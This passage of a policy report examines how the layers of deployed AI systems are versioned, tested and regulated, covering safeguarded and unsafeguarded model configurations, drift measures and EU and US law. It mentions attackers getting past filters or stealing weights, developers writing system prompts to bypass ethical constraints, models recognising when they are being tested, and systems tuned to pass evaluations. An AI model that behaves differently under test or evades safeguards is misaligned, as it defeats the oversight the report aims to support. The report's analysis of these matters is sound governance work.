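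The study was also affected by the problem it investigated. Ferrara had Gemini score 150 answers again a day after the first round, and it relabelled 24 of the 75 it had first labelled as endorsements. The likely cause was an automatic update to the program that connected Ferrara to Gemini, which had begun adding about 520 tokens of its own before each request. Ferrara then kept the program at one version and turned off automatic updates, but the Gemini results for the bias tests date from before that change. Evaluators therefore need to record the versions of the judge and the software around it as carefully as the version of the model being judged.

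### Fable 5 with and without its safeguards

A company can have good reasons to test a system that most customers never receive. Anthropic's June card covers two configurations with the same weights. Fable 5, the public one, has additional safeguards for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is for a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic tests Mythos to learn what the model can do and Fable to learn what the public will experience, and it labels each result accordingly.

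A single figure is not enough, as an invented example shows. Two products each complete 4% of a set of dangerous requests. The first has a capable model that would complete 80% of them, but a filter stops 95% of those. The second has a weak model that completes only 4%, with no filter. If an attacker gets around the filter, the first product will complete 80% of the requests, while the second will still complete 4%. Only a test without safeguards would have revealed this difference.

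Such a test is also relevant to theft. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state actor that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. A thief would not have to get past Fable's classifiers, so we can't judge from Fable's results how much harm the thief could do.

However, the results without safeguards are a poor guide to ordinary use. On cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 scored far above the older Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, which was answering Fable 5's flagged requests. The Fable 5 score fairly reflects what a user gets, but it largely measures Opus 4.8.

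Even testing "with safeguards" can mean different things. Anthropic's apps switch models after a flag, but its main API does not by default. The same test could therefore produce a weaker answer in the app and no answer in the API, and evaluators have to score these results differently.

Results from tests with safeguards also go out of date faster. Anthropic replaced Fable's hidden safeguard within days and its biology classifier by August, so a June test of Fable 5 on biology questions measured a filter that is no longer in use. A June test of Mythos 5 remains informative as long as the weights stay the same.

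The most useful report would give results with and without the safeguards on the same tasks, since the difference measures what the safeguards contribute. It would also identify which version any outside testers used. Anthropic gives some of them versions with and without harmlessness training, which is part of the model itself, so an external result may not apply to either Fable or Mythos as released.

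### Whether an outsider can verify any of this

An API response usually includes a model name, but the company supplies that name. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind a response were the ones evaluated.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reached the same conclusion after reviewing the documentation of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). It looked for a versioned record of what the provider tested, an API identifier for what the provider is serving, and a clear account of which changes lead to new tests. No provider had all three. The two studies address nearly the same question in the same terms and may be related, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected teams would be.

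The ICML paper adds four small experiments, which it calls deployment probes:

- The first looked at replies that steer the user towards something safer without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss.
- The second compared DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints, the addresses to which software sends its requests.
- The third compared languages within a single deployment.
- The fourth repeated requests over 30 days, using settings meant to remove randomness.

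Behaviour could vary in each of these ways. The probes illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is. They also couldn't identify the causes, because no provider publicly tied its service to a tested version.

Such differences can be large. *The Name Is Not the Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how one tester sent 100 harmful requests to one Google model by two routes in June 2026. A panel of AI graders judged that 57% of the requests got harmful answers by one route and 12% by the other. A large gap remained when the tester later compared two routes that reported the same dated version.

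Under that dated version, the share of requests that one route accepted also fell from 57% to 19% in twelve days. With 100 requests, the margin of error on that 38-point drop is no more than about 12 points. The tester used only one model and one intermediary, and could not tell who had changed what, but the drop is enough to show that a dated name doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour.

Outsiders who run more tests like these may be breaking a contract. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms mention it outright. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have clauses against building competing products, which a company could plausibly apply to benchmarking. The count of six therefore depends partly on interpretation, though a cautious university lawyer might well read the clauses the same way. In July 2025 Anthropic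 cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns.

Cohere also earned the largest share of its available points on the whole scorecard, 62.9%, just ahead of OpenAI's 62.2%. A company can evidently publish a lot about its models while forbidding others to check what it publishes.

### An identifier for the whole system

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, already offers a stronger kind of identifier. It labels each deployment with a content hash, a short string calculated from the files. Changing even one bit would almost certainly produce a different hash. Replicate also keeps earlier versions available, so an evaluator who notes the hash can request the same version months later.

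This shows that fixed versions are practical in a commercial service. But the caller still has to trust Replicate to run the files whose hash it reports. Secure hardware could reduce the need for trust by signing a record of what it has loaded, a process called attestation.

A hash of the weights alone would also leave out most of the layers that matter to users. In the LessWrong experiment, the evidence suggested a difference in prompts or policies more than in weights, which such a hash would not have detected. A better identifier would cover the weights, their precision, the system prompt, the filters and the sampling settings.

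Companies could include the system prompt without publishing it. A company would add a long random string to the prompt, publish the hash of the combined text, and show the prompt and string to an auditor in confidence. The auditor could recalculate the hash to confirm that it matched. If the company later edited the prompt and updated the hash, everyone would see that the auditor's certificate no longer applied, though not what had changed.

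Filters can have fixed versions too. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a release platform on which engineers never alter a filter in service, but add a new version beside it. A central program sends each customer's requests to the right version. Engineers can try a new filter on live traffic before relying on it, and return to the old one immediately if it fails.

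Keeping old versions available takes storage and hardware, and it can also put customers at risk. If attackers find a way around one version of a filter, every customer who has locked in that version stays exposed until they switch to another. The same is true of a model with a known fault. A company may therefore have to withdraw a version that an auditor still needs, but it could keep a copy for auditors only.

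### When a change should lead to a new test

Regulations often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change but rarely specify how much a system's behaviour must change to qualify. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score or refusal rate moves past a threshold, or a new dangerous capability appears | Repeat the full evaluation |
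| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The company changes a prompt, filter, router, tool or similar layer | Record and disclose the change within a set time |

The component trigger would help the charity most. It needs no agreement about thresholds, and it covers the layers that companies can change most quickly. But a company may edit its prompts and filters every day, and a reader could easily overlook the one edit that matters among hundreds of trivial ones. The trigger would also fail to catch unauthorized changes, like the one made to Grok's prompt, unless software wrote the log directly from the live system.

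To find the edits that matter, a company can run the same requests before and after each one. *RADE* (2026) recommends using both a fixed set of requests and a fresh set, and gives a simple measure of the difference:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)].

Here *x* is a request and *g* is the type of outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. *D* is the share of requests whose outcome differs between version *t* and the next.

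Suppose the charity's supplier updates its filter and tests it on 500 requests. Thirty harmless questions that the old filter blocked now get answers, and so do twelve dangerous ones. The number of correct outcomes has risen by 18, so a summary score would show an improvement. *D* is 42/500, or 8.4%, and the supplier has 42 changed cases to read, including the twelve dangerous ones.

*SURE*, by Han, Jung and Lee, presents a release check designed for cases where the overall safety score improves but old failures return. The check compares two versions request by request on a fixed set of safety tests, then recommends releasing the update, blocking it or passing it to someone for review. It also produces a short record of the comparison, which an auditor could ask to see.

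*D* does not detect changes in what an answer says. If an update reverses the assistant's advice that "the landlord must return the deposit", both outcomes count as answers and *D* stays at zero, so the supplier has to check correctness separately. Models also vary from run to run, so the supplier should first run the old version twice. If those two runs already differ on 5% of requests, some of an 8.4% difference after an update may be ordinary variation.

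If a company tracks 20 independent measures and sets each threshold to give a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm per update is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Loosening the thresholds would reduce false alarms, but the company could then miss slow changes. With a threshold of 5 points, ten updates that each raise the refusal rate by 2 points would add up to 20 points without crossing the threshold. The company should therefore compare each version with the snapshot it last evaluated in full, as well as with the previous version.

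Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist the triggers because they would cost money, expose companies to more audits and limit their freedom to update quietly. They point out that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already work under rules for reporting changes and testing again. Those products change far less often than a chatbot's system prompt, so the comparison supports the principle more than any particular timetable. The rules would also have to let companies make urgent repairs before testing them, because attackers could exploit a hole in a filter while a company finished a full evaluation.

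Researchers can do part of this checking themselves with modest effort. The position paper *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that authors whose main claims rely on such APIs publish a few test requests, a machine-readable record of the versions they used and a script for rerunning the tests. Readers could then check whether the service had changed since publication. The paper adds that these checks would be easier and more reliable if providers published machine-readable logs of changes in behaviour.

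### Independent testers and tests that companies can learn

Triggers that rely on a company's own measurements need outside checks, and the people who run those checks need legal protection. Abraham and Bucknall therefore recommend a safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period.

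If the company receives that notice before the test and learns which account belongs to the tester, it could treat the account differently, either deliberately or because staff are watching it. Notice after the test but before publication would avoid this and still give the company time to point out mistakes. The ban on commercial aims could also exclude the charity's supplier, or a firm that audits AI products for a living, although both have good reasons to test.

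A company can also tune its system to the tests. If a fixed set of prompts determines whether the company must repeat an expensive evaluation, it has a reason to keep the answers to those prompts steady and pay less attention to everything else. This can happen without intent to cheat, if engineers keep adjusting an update until it passes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly and letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, but they expect this only to reduce the problem. Changing all the prompts at once would make it impossible to compare versions, so a mixture of fixed and new prompts is better than either alone.

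Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues try to get around this by using real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, with identifying details removed. They keep the beginning of each conversation and have the new model write the next reply. The requests therefore resemble what users ask, and a company would find it hard to tune a model to all of them.

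But the method tests only one reply at a time, because the user's next message in the old conversation responded to a different model. Only the company has the conversations, so an outsider would also have to rely on its account of the results unless an auditor could choose the sample and confirm which version wrote the replies.

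## Which laws reach which layer, and who must answer

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law on AI products, but it isn't organised by layer. A company's duties depend on whether it supplies a model or a system, and on whether it provides the system or only uses it. An auditor has to sort the companies into these categories before working out who must answer for a prompt, a filter or a database.

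### Models and systems, providers and deployers

Under the Act, a model is only a component. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, it becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Agents usually count as systems for the same reason. The tenant's assistant is therefore an AI system, which includes the charity's prompt, the supplier's filter and the advice database.

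Under the AI Act, a provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority. Both definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the current text. The housing charity looks like a deployer, but it is probably also the provider if it puts its own name on an assistant that a supplier built for it.

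| Role | Main duties | Who receives the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document training and testing; summarise the training content | Authorities on request; companies building on the model; the public, for the summary only | August 2025 |
| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" | Also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents | The AI Office, part of the Commission | August 2025 |
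| Provider of a chatbot | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Users | August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight | Authorities and deployers | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow instructions, oversee and monitor use, keep logs for at least six months | Authorities; people affected by certain decisions | December 2027 or August 2028 |

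The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Enforcement of the Act's model duties began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

The high-risk duties were also due to apply from that day. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, largely because technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. By October 2026 only one of the standards had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament keeps updated.

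A high-risk system already on the market when its compliance date arrives generally doesn't have to meet the new duties unless its design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to release early and describe later changes as minor. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

Even when all the duties apply, they will do little for the tenant or for candidate A. General advice on deposits is probably not a high-risk use, so the tenant is entitled to little more than being told that the assistant is an AI. University admission is on the high-risk list, but the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only applies rules set by people. A spreadsheet that ranks 19,000 applicants using fixed coefficients is therefore probably outside the Act.

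### When a modification shifts responsibility

Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. A company that instructs a general chatbot to rank job applicants has changed the chatbot's purpose, even if the instructions are only a paragraph long.

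A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements. A change to the purpose that the provider assessed also counts. Suppose a city council has a charity use a high-risk tool to decide who qualifies for emergency housing, and the tool's provider planned for customers to change the language and tone of its letters. If the charity changes the tone, the provider remains responsible. If the charity adds a line that lowers the priority of people with irregular incomes, the tool may become discriminatory or less accurate, which would make the charity the provider.

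It is hard to tell when a change affects compliance, so Abraham and Bucknall want measurable triggers. A charity that edits its prompt every week could make such a change without noticing.

The original provider must then help the new one. Under the July amendments, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly stated that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. It seems fair not to make a company support a use it ruled out, but many companies could add such a sentence to their standard terms. The person refused housing would then face a provider that cannot examine its own system.

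The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and other components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This duty covers filters and databases, which rules about models do not. The July amendments introduced fines for breaching it. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

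A different test applies to changes in the model itself. The Commission issued guidelines for model providers in July 2025, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists them among the current guidance. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a model provider if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

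Computation is a convenient measure because a company can calculate it before starting work, but it doesn't show how much the work will change a model's answers. Writing a system prompt requires no training, and compressing a model may require very little, yet both can greatly change the answers.

### Who supervises a product with several makers

If one company or corporate group makes both the model and the system, the AI Office alone supervises the system, with exceptions for areas such as policing and regulated products. The Office can order the company to give access to the system, explain it, preserve records, and admit inspectors to its offices. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic therefore can't respond to a regulator's questions about its own chatbot by referring it to another regulator.

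If the charity's supplier builds on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model while a national authority supervises the system. Both may lack a complete view of how a request passes through the product. Supervision is therefore most divided in cases where responsibility is already divided. A national authority can ask the AI Office to examine a system under the Office's control, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

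### What the AI Office learns about system prompts

The clearest European rule on system prompts is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, sets out what Measure 7.1 of the Code requires in that report:

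- the principles the model should follow
- how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions
- the topics on which it should refuse
- the system prompt

The Code refers to "the system prompt", although a company may use several with one model. Chan argues that the report should include the prompts for all the company's own products, including its website, mobile apps and API. These prompts can differ. xAI's chat prompt for Grok 4 had an instruction about political questions that its API prompt lacked, so an official who saw only one could misjudge xAI's safeguards against manipulation.

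This is one researcher's interpretation, and the AI Office may not share it. It fits the purpose of the model report, which is to let the Office judge whether a company's safeguards match the risks. Chan thinks the Code probably does not cover prompts written by other companies, because a developer cannot foresee them. If so, no model report would include the charity's prompt.

Chan also suggests that officials compare the prompts they receive with those that outsiders have extracted. This is a good use for the public collections, but prompts change so often that a difference would only justify asking why.

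Companies send the report to the AI Office. The Code asks them to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a signatory can meet Measure 7.1 without showing users its prompts. Security and companies' other reasons for secrecy are weaker reasons to withhold information from a regulator that must keep trade secrets confidential.

Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way, and the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's. The Code can therefore influence companies that never signed it, but an auditor can't assume every developer has sent in its prompts.

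### What US rules require

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, also applies to models. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

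Anyone can read these documents, which is an advantage over the European reports. But SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish system prompts. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the state attorney general can seek the law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

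SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gives bad advice about self-harm to one person at a time does not fit this definition, however many people it harms in total.

California passed another law in 2025, SB 243, to address that kind of harm. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and to publish details of it. People injured by a violation can sue. The company that offers the chatbot is responsible even if another company made the model, so the law could apply to a companion app that uses Fable 5 without the instructions Anthropic added on its own site.

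Federal rules mention system prompts directly, but only for government purchases. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the order, vendors may disclose their system prompt, specifications or evaluations to show what ideological judgements they have built in, and agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

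The White House budget office added guidance in December 2025 (memorandum M-26-04). Agencies should obtain basic documents from vendors, such as a usage policy and a model or system card, and can ask for more detail, including about system prompts, where a purchase calls for it. This information goes to the agency, not the public, and someone who gets a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot gains no right to see the prompt. If the vendor breaks the terms, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the product.

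### Where the EU's highest court locates a decision

European data protection law is the best way for some people to get an explanation, because it applies to decisions about individuals regardless of the technology used. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to these decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

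In SCHUFA (C-634/21), a lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It explained the method in general terms but refused to disclose the weights, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the decisions. If that were right, she could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

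The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal.

This is close to asking which layer decides. Suppose a bank accepts 95% of applicants above a certain score and 3% of those below it, and the gap is just as wide among otherwise similar applicants. The score then largely decides, even if an employee signs every letter. If the rates were 60% and 50%, the bank would have a good argument that its own assessment mattered more. The Court set no numerical threshold, so a national court would have to judge the cases in between.

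In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough if she could not understand it. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

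A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The words "actually applied" would matter in any layered system. If a separate cut-off had rejected an applicant before a lender's scoring model ran, the lender could not satisfy them with a general account of the model. They would also help where a programme displays one set of weights but ranks by another, as the French deputies suspected.

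A Parcoursup applicant could try to extend the SCHUFA ruling by showing that a committee almost always follows its spreadsheet. The applicant would still have to overcome the French rules protecting committees' deliberations and show that the members' review made little difference. The tenant has a weaker case, because wrong advice about a deposit may cost the tenant money but isn't a decision the assistant makes about the tenant.

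The AI Act adds a right to an explanation for some high-risk uses. Under *Article 86*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a deployer must explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The site gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

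Article 86 also places the duty on the deployer alone. A bank that buys a scoring system could again be the only company required to explain it, and might again not know how. Applicants may therefore still need the SCHUFA ruling, which lets them question the company that calculated the score.

### Who pays when the answer is wrong

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that travellers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

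Air Canada suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024, holding that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and, in a passage Lin and colleagues quote, "did not take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate". It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply and considered the matter closed, so no appeal followed.

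Moffatt won without having to show which layer had failed, even though the airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. He used the chatbot weeks before ChatGPT's release, so it may not have had a system prompt. Lin and colleagues nonetheless present the case as one that better instructions in the prompt could have prevented.

The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would help the tenant, who could argue that the charity offered the advice and should have checked it. The charity might reply that it gave free general information and told people to consult an adviser. If the charity lost, it would need a good contract and a run log to recover the money from its supplier.

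The Shanghai case concerned the people who wrote the prompts. In September 2025 a district court convicted two developers of the companion app Alien Chat of producing obscene material for profit, and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. According to Lin and colleagues, the court found that the two had "written and modified system prompts to bypass the ethical constraints". Both appealed, and the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the case in January 2026. The convictions become final only if that court upholds them.

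Lin and colleagues conclude from one criminal case that legal responsibility falls on whoever controls the system prompt. That conclusion is too broad, because the lower court found that the developers in that case had deliberately evaded safeguards to make money. The case doesn't show that a charity commits a crime if its prompt has a harmful effect nobody intended. Judges in such cases should also ask whether the model would have produced the obscene replies without the prompt.

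A new EU directive on product liability applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim from the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as the tenant's lost deposit.

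### Who answers for each layer now

The table shows how these rules apply as of early December 2026. The first four rows are for a tenant's assistant that operates in the EU and isn't high-risk.

| Layer | Who controls it | Main duty | Who receives the information | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Its developer | Document and test it under the AI Act | AI Office; supplier | Supplier can complain to the AI Office |
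| Developer's own prompts and filters | The developer | Report them under the Code, if it signed and the model has systemic risk | AI Office | AI Office can investigate; tenant has no right to see the report |
| Charity's system prompt | The charity | No duty to disclose the text | Nobody by right | Tenant may claim for wrong advice |
| Scaffolding, filter and database | The supplier | Mostly whatever its contract requires | The charity, if the contract provides for it | Charity can claim under the contract |
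| Credit score that largely decides a loan | The credit agency | Explain the procedure actually applied | The person scored | Data protection authority or court |
| Parcoursup committee's formula | The programme | Give criteria and reasons after a refusal | The rejected candidate | Administrative court, for a public programme |
| Parcoursup national algorithm | The ministry | Publish the code | Everyone | Administrative court |

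The charity's contract with its supplier could require the supplier to keep run logs, announce changes to filters and databases, and help investigate complaints. Without such terms, the charity might have to compensate the tenant for a fault it can't identify.

### Whether to regulate models or deployed systems

Regulating models is practical because few companies train the most capable ones. An office with fifty specialists could examine ten developers closely, but not 50,000 products. Regulating models can also address faults that many products share. Suppose 200 companies build on a model that recommends a helpline that has closed. If the developer publishes a corrected prompt and 95% of the companies copy it, ten products still give out the wrong number. If the developer successfully retrains the model instead, every product that adopts the new version is fixed.

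The best argument for regulating the model itself is that any dangerous capabilities remain when someone steals the weights or gets around a filter. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, and the company can't recall the weights. Regulators therefore need to see the results of tests run without safeguards before the model is released.

Training compute is only a rough guide to which models to examine, because a different scaffold can sharply raise a model's score without extra training, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Tests for dangerous capabilities should therefore include the best scaffold an attacker could plausibly use.

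Model rules do much less about harms that arise from a particular use. In the invented refusal test, for example, the model's developer could not have found out by testing the model that the supplier's filter caused most of the refusals. A developer also can't anticipate every prompt, database and group of users.

System rules cover these differences, but they burden deployers, many of which are small. A charity with six employees can't run the tests that Anthropic runs. The AI Act limits this burden by reserving its heaviest duties for high-risk uses. That is a reasonable compromise, but it means the tenant must rely on ordinary liability law if a wrong answer costs them a month's rent.

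The EU took another approach in a ban that began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it either intends its system to produce such material, or lacks reasonable safeguards in a system from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it. The safeguards the EU lists include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, designing prompts safely, and filtering content.

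The provider can choose which layers to strengthen, but can't excuse a bad result by showing that one layer passed a test. This approach works well when people can easily agree that a result is unacceptable. It would be much harder to apply to housing advice, where lawyers may disagree about the right answer.

| Harm | Where rules are most useful | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks | Model, including tests without safeguards | The capability remains if a filter fails |
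| A fault that many products inherit | Model, with warnings to companies building on it | One repair can reach many products |
| Wrong advice from an old database | Deployed system | The model's developer doesn't control the database |
| Unfair refusal of a loan, job or university place | The whole decision procedure | Weights, cut-offs and human review can all change the result |
| A chatbot persona that manipulates users | Deployed system, starting with the prompt | A model may follow harmful instructions |
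| Sexual images of real people without consent | Both | Training, prompts and filters can each prevent them |

When many products inherit a fault from a model, the effectiveness of model rules also depends on who is warned about it. The AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to disclose the models' limitations to companies that build on them. A company making a wellness app could therefore reasonably expect a warning about the closed helpline. If another organisation only offers that app to its members, the Act gives neither the organisation nor its members a right to the same warning.
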